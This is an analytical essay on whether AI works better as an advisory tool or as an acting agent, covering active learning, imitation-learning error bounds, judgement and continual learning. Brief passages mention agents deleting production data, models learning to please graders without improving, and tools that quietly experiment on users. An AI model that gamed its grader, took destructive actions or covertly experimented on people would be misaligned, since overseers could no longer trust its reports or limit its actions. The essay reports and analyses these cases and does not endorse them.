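| Which parts of an input to concentrate on, and for how long | Attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of a sentence or image | Yes |
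| Which stored examples to train on, and how much to adjust after each | Spending more training on the hard examples | Yes |
| Its own design | An automated search over the number and type of layers | Yes |
| Which new data to collect | Asking for labels on the images it would learn most from | Only through a person |
| What to try in an environment | Playing games against itself, or testing movements of a robot arm | In a simulation, but not in the world |

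Almost every current language model uses attention, including the one behind a plain chat window. So the top rows show that choosing is useful, but they don't show that Karnofsky's kind of tool has to be less intelligent, because nobody proposed banning those choices. The dispute is about new data and experiments.

Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go program. It first reached roughly professional level by learning to predict the moves in a large set of human games. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that no human game contained. He also mentions YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning. The lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and explained that the new system accounted for how a recommendation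 would affect what people watched later.

Both examples show that acting during training can add a lot to a system's capability, but not that the finished system has to act. AlphaGo would choose moves just as well if it only displayed them to a human player. YouTube's recommender only displays suggestions, though it clearly influences the people who see them.

### Whether an agent can always imitate a tool

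Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do anything a tool can, because one of its options is to communicate and do nothing else. Where acting doesn't help, it can match the tool, and where acting does help, it can do better. If $\Pi_{\text{tool}}$ is the set of strategies open to a tool, $\Pi_{\text{agent}}$ is the larger set open to an agent, and $V$ measures how well a strategy performs, then

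$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

because adding options never makes the best option worse.

This argument compares the best strategies that exist, and training may not find them. Gwern therefore adds that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. Suppose testing a new price costs a shop £20,000 in lost sales and has a 50% chance of bringing in an extra £5,000 a week. The average gain is £2,500 a week, so the test takes eight weeks to break even. If the shop is closing in a month, an agent that runs the test will on average do worse than a tool that cannot run it.

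Even when both conditions hold, the two sides of the inequality can be equal. Gwern concedes that a reader might accept the proof and still think tools and agents are equally intelligent. The proof therefore shows only that an agent is no worse in principle, and the argument that agents are better depends on examples. Gwern also acknowledges that systems are harder to build when they learn to make more of their own choices. They can need much more computing power, and some of the data goes into training the extra flexibility.

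### Ten chosen tests or a thousand random ones

His most precise evidence comes from active learning, in which the learner picks the examples it wants labelled. Suppose the retailer's checkout page fails for every basket above some value between £0 and £1,000, and somebody wants to find that value to within £1. They could look through past orders, which have more or less random values. After $n$ orders, the closest one on either side of the limit will typically be about £1,000/$n$ away, so this takes on the order of a thousand orders. Somebody who can place test orders would start at £500 and, if that order fails, try £250 next. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

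*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives the general rates for this kind of problem. To reduce its error to $\varepsilon$, a learner given random examples needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, while one that chooses its examples needs a number proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The gap grows quickly with precision. At an error of one part in a million, the first needs roughly a million examples and the second roughly 20.

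For other problems, they point out, choosing tests helps little or not at all. Suppose the page fails only for baskets inside some unknown band £1 wide. A test at £500 will almost certainly succeed, which reveals almost nothing about where the band is. The learner may need around a thousand tests to hit it once, which is no better than looking at past orders. After one hit, it can find both edges quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A customer complaint that mentions the basket value would save nearly all of that work. Many open-ended problems are more like the band than the limit, because the hard part is finding out where to look.

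The rates also assume that some simple rule fits the data perfectly. If failures occasionally strike at random, repeating a test deals with them. It is much worse if even the best rule gets a share $\eta$ of cases wrong and those cases could fall anywhere. Price and Zhou cite a lower bound for this situation, proportional to

$$d\,\frac{\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the rules are (1 for a single limit) and $\varepsilon$ is now the error on top of $\eta$. With $\eta$ at 10% and $\varepsilon$ at 1/1000, this comes to about 10,000 tests, ignoring constant factors, where the clean version of the problem needed ten.

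A learner that picks its own tests can also mislead itself for a while. In an example from Price and Zhou, the learner starts by giving one theory a 90% chance, another almost 10%, and the theory that fits best a one-in-a-million chance. It sensibly tests the cases on which the two leading theories disagree. On those cases the favourite is right every time and the best theory only three times out of four, so the best theory becomes even less likely. The learner recovers only after it has ruled out the runner-up and starts to test other cases. Similarly, an agent that is sure the retailer's trouble is either the weather or a competitor could spend days on well-designed tests to decide between the two when the cause is something else.

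In the checkout example, a tool could print "try £500" and leave somebody in the office to place the order. The same ten tests would give the same information. Karnofsky had already allowed for this when he said that a tool could state what data it would collect. The benefit of active learning comes from choosing the data, and a person can collect it as long as there isn't too much of it.

Some skills are hard to learn from randomly collected data. Gwern imagines a data set of random robot-arm movements. Gripping an object takes a long and finely adjusted sequence of movements, so the data would probably contain no successful grips to learn from. A system that can try its best guess, learn from the result and try again will eventually succeed, but it may need thousands of attempts, and nobody wants to approve each one.

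A tool with many users can avoid part of this problem. Millions of drivers follow Google Maps' directions, and their phones report what happened to the traffic. Gwern says that Google doubtless also runs constant experiments on its users, and he calls the result a "secret agent". This is a problem for anyone who relies on tools being safe. It also weakens his own argument about intelligence, because a system that only gives advice can still learn from the consequences.

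### Why copying an expert can go wrong

A developer might try to avoid trial and error by recording people who are good at a task and training a system to copy them. Researchers call this imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system learns to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation and does not act until training is over.

Experts don't get into the situations where a beginner most needs help. A good driver's recordings show the middle of the road. If a model trained on them drifts towards the verge, it encounters views that hardly appear in its data, so it is more likely to steer badly again and end up somewhere even less familiar. Gwern gives the example of Go models trained only on human games, which can have serious trouble with some very bad strategies because no human in the data set would have played them.

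Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the total cost the expert runs up over $T$ steps, where no step costs more than 1. Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. Then the copy's total cost satisfies

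$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Now suppose a system has the same error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it gets into by itself. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, so a system that is wrong 1% of the time on a task with 100 steps. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound allows an extra cost of 100, which means that the system could fail at every single step. With $u = 1$, the other bound allows an extra cost of 1. These are worst cases, and Ross and colleagues also quote a milder one in which the expected number of mistakes is

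$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The same numbers give about 29 mistakes. The formula describes, for example, a system that continues an alternating sequence by looking at the last item it wrote. After one slip, every item is wrong until another slip happens to correct the sequence.

The two 1% error rates measure different things. A system that is 99% accurate on an expert's recordings may be far less accurate in the situations its own actions lead to, and it generally has to visit those situations to do well in them. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, in which the half-trained system acts and the expert says what to do in each situation it reached. Those answers are added to the data, and the system is trained again. They tried it on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where it beat earlier approaches. DAgger supports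 Gwern's view in that the system has to act during training, but it doesn't use rewards, and the expert supplies all the right answers.

The second bound also depends on $u$, which is small if the expert could quickly repair any mistake. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is then also 100. For the manager's agent, a bad search query wastes a minute, but a discount sent to every customer can't be taken back.

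Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that pure imitation does not always lead to the $T^2$ growth that researchers had commonly attributed to it for more than a decade. They analyse behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, which penalises a system according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual choice and is the usual loss for training language models. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the system uses one set of learned rules for every step that is flexible enough to reproduce the expert exactly, its total shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to $T$, even though it never acts during training. Going from 10 steps to 100 would then require about ten times as many recordings to keep the same total shortfall, rather than the hundred times suggested by the older analysis. Under these conditions,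 letting the learner act and ask the expert for corrections brings no general improvement.

Foster and colleagues also trained copies of expert systems on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and longer tasks did not make the copies worse once they had put the scores on a common scale. Their results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut. The $T^2$ growth can return with an expert who sometimes chooses differently in the same situation. Compounding error is therefore a risk of pure imitation, but not inevitable. The guarantee also requires an expert whose choices depend only on things the system can see, and recordings of people at work often don't meet that condition.

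### When a system takes its own choice as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain what goes wrong when the recordings leave out something the expert knew. Their example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. In the recordings that the system trains on, whichever box is opened contains the prize.

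As a prediction about the expert, that is perfectly correct. But now the system has to choose, and nobody has told it where the prize is. It picks a box at random, say box 1. In its data, people opened box 1 only when the prize was in box 1, so it concludes that the prize must be there:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{opened box 1}) = 1$$

The right answer treats the choice as something that the system did, which carries no information about where the prize was beforehand. In the notation of causal statistics,

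$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The system treats its own guess as an expert's informed decision, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion. They illustrate it with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that they are.

The retail manager could have the same problem. An experienced analyst who writes "the fall was due to the weather" has usually checked something first, but may not say what in the report. A model trained on many such reports learns that supporting detail tends to follow a sentence like that. If it then writes the sentence as a guess, it may continue as though someone had checked.

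The system can avoid this problem by updating its beliefs on the results of its actions and never on the fact that it chose them. Ortega and colleagues show that developers can train for this, but the training requires some knowledge of cause and effect in the data. The problem also disappears if the system can see whatever the expert saw. In many real settings, the system can infer the hidden fact from its input, which limits the damage.

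This result and the one on compounding error both concern what happens when people train a system to predict and then put it in charge. They are reasons to expect trouble from an agent built from a pure predictor, but they don't show that a predictor makes a poor adviser. They therefore also lend some support to Karnofsky's side.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Some critics go further and say that a system that only observes can learn correlations but never causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl making this claim in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, then test whether a system can learn how to experiment only from records of others' experiments.

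The experiment used a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. The connections change every round. The system first gets five steps to set variables and watch what happens to the rest. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and has to choose what to set. An expert program generated the training data by testing each variable in turn, working out the connections and then making the best choice. The system learned only by predicting the expert's next action.

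In all of the training data, D never had any effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the system act in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. The system ran its tests, discovered the link and used it, whereas one that had only memorised which variables tend to matter would have ignored D. The system earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied only on correlations.

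In a version with ten variables, a cue told the system which five were relevant. It learned to test exactly those five, even for combinations that had not appeared in training. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it a puzzle in which either colour, shape or texture mattered, and the model could alter objects to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of these features. The model could solve puzzles about the third only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

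This is good evidence against the idea that passive training can never produce an experimenter. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data don't become merely correlational when someone reads about them in a scientific paper instead of writing it. Internet text contains many accounts of people trying something and explaining what happened, including many from programmers fixing bugs.

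It also fits the examples of the prize and the frog better than it may seem to. The expert in the five-variable world learned everything from tests that were part of the record, so the learner could see the grounds for each choice, whereas the expert with the boxes had private information. A retailer's old reports would be good training material if they showed which regions the analyst compared and what the comparisons revealed, but much poorer if they recorded only the decision.

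Lampinen and colleagues caution that their worlds are tiny, with a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and they expect systems trained by acting to generally develop more robust strategies. The system also has to run its own tests on a new problem rather than only watch. Their work therefore undermines the claim that a model must act in training, but not the claim that somebody must act in use, whether that is the model or a person following its suggestions.

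### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, thinks language models change the whole dispute. A forklift can't decide to lift anything, but a weak person driving one can lift more than a champion weightlifter. He suggests that intelligence can work the same way. A large model trained to continue text has a great deal of intelligence but no goals, and a person or an agent can use it for whatever they want. Since almost any question can be written as text to continue, a model that kept getting better at this would become a general problem-solver. His example is giving a model a year's physics papers and asking it to predict the next one.

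Readers naturally asked him about Gwern's essay. Barak replied that he didn't dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them, and that he wasn't claiming a person must always be involved. His point is about where the ability comes from. He estimated that developers spent 99.9% of the computing power behind a model like GPT-3.5 on learning to predict text, and that a light "adapter" then turned the result into a chatbot. He adds that nobody could run 3.6 trillion training steps by having a system act and wait for a reward each time. (That figure is closer to the number of word fragments in a large training set than to the number of updates, since developers process text in big batches, but the comparison survives.)

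Training a model on existing documents has a large practical advantage over training an agent on pass/fail results. The documents are already written, and the model can be corrected on every word. An agent that works for a day and then learns only whether it passed or failed gets at most one bit of information from that work. Gwern partly agrees, since he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

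Barak's argument is weakest where it moves from computing power to intelligence. The share of computing power used for one part of training doesn't show how much that part contributed to the result. A surgeon spends more years at school than in surgical training, but still needs the surgical training to operate safely. One commenter on his post accepted that prediction gives a model most of its knowledge, but thought the claim that it also gives the model most of its intelligence was either less true or less interesting than Barak supposed. The 99.9% figure also dates from 2023. Developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning since then, so the share for a current model is probably lower.

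### How the argument looks after language models

Barak was right about the order of events. Models that had only learned to predict text could translate, write code, summarise and answer questions on nearly any subject before anyone let them act. A reader who had only the 2010s examples in Gwern's essay to go on would not have expected this. Gwern had warned that purely supervised models would have "huge gaping holes" in their understanding and become stupid outside routine use. Language models do have holes, but they are useful across a far wider range of tasks than his warning suggests.

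After seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, Gwern added a note on this, observing that imitation learning is a form of reinforcement learning on a fixed batch of data. The point has some merit, because the text was written by people, who have goals and report on what they tried. But if learning from fixed documents counts as the agent's way of learning, then the success of language models can't count against him. The claim that agents are more intelligent than tools also loses most of its content, because Karnofsky's tool would be allowed to read any amount of text.

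On the other hand, reinforcement learning has added something that prediction hadn't supplied. AlphaGo is the clearest case, because the same program went from professional level to superhuman once it could play against itself. A more modest example is the small language model that learned to ask useful questions when researchers rewarded it for asking. Developers have used reinforcement learning most in coding, where agents also now do their longest pieces of work.

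How much each kind of training contributes to a current model is harder to say. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning doesn't settle it, because the later version has had more training as well as a different kind. A fair test would train two copies of one model with equal computing power, one on more text (including detailed records of experts at work) and the other by acting. Both copies would then answer the same questions as advisers, without tools. If the copy that had learned by acting gave better advice, Gwern would be right about training. Letting both copies act would then show how much the ban on acting in use had limited them.

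For the retail manager, the two restrictions probably matter to different degrees. A chat assistant built on a current model keeps whatever benefit came from letting the model act in training, even when it can only talk. But it loses the chance to run a query, see an odd result and follow it up. The manager can make up for some of this by pasting in each result, though that would take an afternoon.

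The lack of practice in training may be harder to fix for this sort of work. A program can score a Go game or a piece of code in seconds and do it millions of times. The manager's agent would have to cut a price and wait for the quarter's sales figures, which might have changed for some other reason.

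## The view that current AI lacks judgement even when it is free to act

Some critics think that freedom to act, in training or in use, won't give current AI the judgement that open-ended work needs. Even if the manager's agent could query every database, change any price and practise on simulated quarters, it might still wrongly blame the weather.

Supporters of this view make two different claims. The conceptual claim is that an AI is a tool however much it does by itself, because nothing matters to it. The empirical claim is that present methods don't yet produce judgement, though better ones might. Evidence about how well agents work is directly relevant to the empirical claim but barely relevant to the conceptual one.

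### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith set out the conceptual claim that AI lacks judgement for general readers in Scientific American's *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He called what AI does "reckoning", a word he took from Thomas Hobbes. A reckoning system manipulates the representations it receives as input. Smith applied the word both to early programs that followed logical rules and to neural networks that find patterns in huge amounts of data. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he defined judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suits the situation.

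His example is a cup of coffee that seems to leap two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe what he saw, and would suspect that he had blinked or that somebody had jostled the desk, because he holds his perceptions accountable to the world. Similarly, an analyst who sees in the database that a busy shop sold nothing for three weeks rings the shop to ask about the till. A system that only reckons might report the shop as the main cause of a fall in sales.

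Smith thought that judgement takes more than a good model of the world. Something must be at stake for the system, and it must care whether it is right, or "give a damn", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland. Smith also pointed out that people don't leave children in charge of other children. After a disaster, the child in charge might protest that it did everything it was told, but no list of instructions covers everything that matters.

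Hubert Dreyfus had made much of this argument decades earlier, most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people see what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which they could never write out in full. A program that works from rules needs more rules to determine which facts matter, and then rules for applying those. Smith thought neural networks had overcome part of the problem, because programmers no longer have to divide the world into objects and properties for them. But he still held that nothing matters to the machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks his verdict applies to language models too. She argues in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026) that they learn from text in which people have already made sense of the world.

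Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is not an agent* (2025). The paper responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had called AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan says an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. Her list closely follows one by the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used the last two terms for regulating one's own conduct and examining one's own thoughts. She writes that machines are "currently" incapable of these things, so her argument doesn't strictly imply that AI is a tool by nature. She also thinks AI should remain under human control, which could be right even if a machine met all her conditions.

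Something with nothing at stake may still not be a tool. In her 2025 talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the tool view a very reasonable starting point, but suggests that advanced AI may come to resemble a market or a bureaucracy. Neither is a being with a mind, but nobody can pick one up, use it and put it down, and it still makes sense to ask what each is optimising for.

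### Whether caring explains the failures

A model has no more at stake when it writes a compiler than when it advises a retailer, yet it is much better at writing the compiler. So a lack of stakes can't by itself explain why agents do badly at open-ended work. Smith could answer that writing a compiler is reckoning, while the retailer's problem needs judgement. That is plausible, but someone has to say in advance which tasks need judgement. Otherwise people will apply the label to whatever AI still does badly, much as they stopped treating mental arithmetic as a sign of genius once machines could do it.

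*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay on Smith's book, calls his standard highly idealised and finds its implications for the use of AI less clear than he suggested. People often fall short of the standard too. A retailer choosing between an agent and a tired analyst needs to know how often each makes mistakes, and whether either of them cares is relevant only if it affects their error rate.

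Researchers could build a fair test from the coffee cup example by planting impossible records in a company's data, without telling the agent, and seeing whether it doubts the data. The document-collecting agent in *Forage V2* made a similar mistake when it treated what it had found as everything that existed. If agents caught such faults as often as competent staff did, in fields where nobody had trained them to look, that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI lacks judgement in practice.

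Good work by an agent wouldn't show that it cared about anything. Smith's conceptual claim could still be true, but it would no longer explain any bad work. An agent that reliably checked its conduct against a standard and corrected it would count against Margaryan, if that is what she means by self-reactiveness. If self-reactiveness requires an inner life, no record of what the agent did could show whether it met that condition.

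### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made an empirical case for this view in a keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He says AI is still much better at tasks whose results somebody can verify, and he expects this to hold even if an AI system builds its own successor. In doing so, it could greatly improve things that are easy to measure, such as speed, but not necessarily creativity, because researchers don't have a clear test for it.

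Narayanan offers some hypotheses about what current AI is missing. People seem to build their ideas from a small stock of very reusable concepts. They also improve how they represent a problem while they work on it, so somebody can sleep on it and find it easier the next day. He thinks today's models can't do this, though he says the idea needs testing.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributed the pattern to how developers train models. In a spring 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy*, he says that language models automate tasks whose results somebody can verify, and so reward in training, whereas ordinary software automates what a programmer can specify. He says the developer also has to care about the task, and that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because somebody decided to add a large amount of chess data.

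The abilities of current AI models can be very uneven. Leading models can restructure a program of 100,000 lines, but Karpathy says that if someone wants to wash a car and the car wash is 50 metres away, the same models advise walking because it is so close, which would leave the car behind.

AI agents may struggle to learn a task even when success is easy to check. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for the podcast, asks why agents have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites when it is easy to see whether they ordered the right item. He answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that agents can practise it many times. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same coding problem in identical sandboxes, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.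 Developers can build replicas of popular websites for practice, but nobody can build a replica of an election, a court case or a new business that is good enough to learn from, and the same is true of the manager's request.

On this view, some of the shortfall in judgement comes from training, and developers could remove that part by building more checks and replicas. The rest is, for now, a limit in what the models can do.

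The argument would fail if agents improved as quickly on work that is hard to check as they do on code. This is hard to measure, but Narayanan's group has a promising method. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have already studied but whose results are not yet public. The agents can't look up the answer, and those researchers can judge their work.

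### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan divides software work into three layers. Deciding covers finding out what customers need and planning what to build. Executing is writing and debugging the code. Delivering includes testing, maintenance, fitting the program into the customer's systems, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. AI reduces the work of executing, which he estimates was only about a third of the original total. The work in the other two layers may even be growing.

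A standard formula shows how much this limits the gain. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If coding takes a third of the job's total time ($f = 1/3$), coding ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.4 times faster. Even instant coding would only make it 1.5 times faster.

An agent made a poor decision in one of Karpathy's own projects. He had asked it to build an app in which customers signed in through Google and paid through Stripe, a payments company. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe would have lost their credits. Karpathy compares agents to interns, and says that people still have to supply taste, judgement and some oversight.

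But AI's progress in the outer layers could be slow for reasons other than poor judgement. An agent that can't talk to customers can't find out what they want, which is a design limit. Somebody also has to be accountable for the finished product, and a company may want that to be a person however good the agent is. A better test of judgement would give an agent the same access to customers as a product manager and compare their decisions a year later. If the agent's products did as well, Narayanan's view of the deciding layer would be wrong, even if a person still had to sign off on them.

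Karpathy, who joined Anthropic in May 2026 according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, now says that advanced AI can finish in weeks some work that would have taken top experts years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that he also worries that people can't keep up with the output. One of his examples is a set of 722 mathematics manuscripts that may occupy mathematicians for a while.

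### Two properties out of three

Narayanan also claims that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties. It can be general-purpose, it can do high-stakes work, or it can run automatically. A retailer might use each pair like this:

| The agent is | It isn't | An example in retail |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose and high-stakes | Automated | It investigates the fall in sales and proposes a discount, which the manager approves |
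| General-purpose and automated | High-stakes | It sorts and summarises customer comments overnight |
| High-stakes and automated | General-purpose | A purpose-built system blocks suspicious card payments |

Narayanan's main reason is reliability, which his group found had improved far less than accuracy over about two years. He partly blames how companies build agents. Someone using AI for creative writing wants surprises, while a company automating its invoices wants the same result every time, yet developers use much the same model for both. Narayanan wants different harnesses and even different post-training for the two uses. Developers may therefore be able to remove part of the limit with methods they already have.

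Companies do sometimes run agents with all three properties, and he mentions agents that deleted production data, so the existence of such an agent doesn't refute him. A general-purpose agent would refute him if it did high-stakes work unsupervised for a long time and made no more serious mistakes than the staff it replaced.

Showing that an agent rarely causes disasters takes a lot of evidence. If an agent causes a disaster with probability $p$ on each task, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below one in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks without a disaster, so a month of trials without one wouldn't be enough for most companies.

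### Learning on the job

A language model might misread the February figures year after year, a mistake a new analyst would probably make only once, because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body. The model can read notes from earlier sessions, but it doesn't learn from them the way it learned from training. Updating the weights with each new experience is risky because new material can overwrite old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

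In the October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy listed agents' inability to keep learning among the reasons why nobody could yet treat one as an employee. He guessed that fixing all these problems would take about ten years. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, had earlier written on its site that a model could already tidy up his transcripts, but he still hired a person because the model couldn't learn his preferences over time.

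Patel's later essay also presents the opposing argument. Many employees need six months before they are worth their salary, so a model that could keep six months of work in its context window (the text it can process at once) might never need to change its weights. Patel objects that this uses too much memory. By his figures, Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for every token (a word or part of a word) in its context, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the model's weights. He accepts that researchers have several promising ways to reduce this, and doubts that memory is the real bottleneck.

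He sees more difficulty in deciding what to change in the weights. Training a model to reproduce a transcript of its working day would be pointless, because people get better at a job by keeping a few lessons from each day. One idea that he finds promising is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that has more experience:

1. The model works through a long session and builds up a context $c$, which includes what it tried and what the user corrected.
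2. A copy without that context attempts a task $x$ and writes an answer $y$, one token at a time.
3. At each token, the training program compares the probabilities the copy gave with those the experienced version would have given.
4. It adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the difference.

One way to write the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

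where $p_\theta$ is the copy, $p$ is the experienced version, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This needs no automatic check, and the copy gets a correction at every token. But the experienced version must have learned the right lesson. If it spent the session convinced that the weather was to blame, the method would build that mistake into the weights. Patel imagines users approving a week's work before the model learns from it, which puts the judgement back with the user.

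Researchers disagree about how close they are to solving catastrophic forgetting, in which models lose what they learned earlier as they learn new things. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, lets some weights change quickly while others change slowly to protect older knowledge. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that this was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that it probably only made models forget a little less. The model built to test it had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually.

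Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That hasn't obviously happened in the products people use. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after July 2026, says that agents still rely on text files that the harness inserts into their context, and that Claude's memory sometimes brings up irrelevant details.

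I think fixed weights explain well why an agent may stay a beginner at a particular company. They explain poor judgement in general less well, because an experienced consultant can often ask the right questions on the first morning, before learning anything about the company. An employer could test the argument by having a new employee and an agent with a notebook do the same job for six months. If the agent improved as much as the employee with its original weights, it wouldn't need to learn in the way Patel describes.

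### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system for this work. One of his best-known arguments is that they write one token at a time, so mistakes accumulate. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the model can't repair them. Coding agents now repair many of their own mistakes by running the code and reading the error message. Long programs that work are therefore strong evidence against the argument in that form.

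LeCun's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that text teaches too little about how the world works. He thinks an intelligent system should predict the consequences of possible actions and use those predictions to plan. Karnofsky sketched a similar program for Tallinn. An agent that proposes a 15% discount may have written something plausible about what retailers do without predicting what these customers will do. LeCun would be wrong if language models without a separate model of the world could plan as well as people in unfamiliar situations.

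### Fallen ceilings and model judges

Sceptics about AI have a poor record with predictions of this sort. Dreyfus was scornful of 1960s chess programs, and one beat him in 1967. Toner recalls headlines in 2022 about deep learning hitting a wall, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" as employees, but found December's coding agents so good that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. In 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, rose from near zero within months.

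This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will never do something. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan's argument, which implies rapid progress on chess, code and puzzles because a program can check the results.

A more direct reply is that developers can train models on work that people or other models grade. Karpathy himself expects this. He suggests that a council of language models could judge writing well enough for its grades to be used in training, and he thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. If nine judges each choose the better of two essays 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes, so a council of the models that told Karpathy to walk to the car wash would have approved that advice.

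A model can also learn to please its graders without getting better at the work. Pathways AI says that developers have put a great deal of effort into training models on tasks that are hard to check, but that this doesn't yet seem to have produced large gains. It still rates models' judgement below an intern's in many parts of software engineering, the field where they have had the most practice. Better evidence of progress would be a model that trains on graded work in some fields and then makes better decisions in others, according to experts who had no part in the grading.

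## The view that models could handle more autonomy than they are given

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued almost the opposite, based on records of how people use them. It claims that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can already handle more autonomy than they exercise. If so, the retail manager who approves an agent's queries one by one may be holding back a system that could have finished the job alone. The shortfall would then be a design limit, and looser permissions would remove it.

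### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main evidence for the claim. It draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from the public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it analysed each one separately.

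Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

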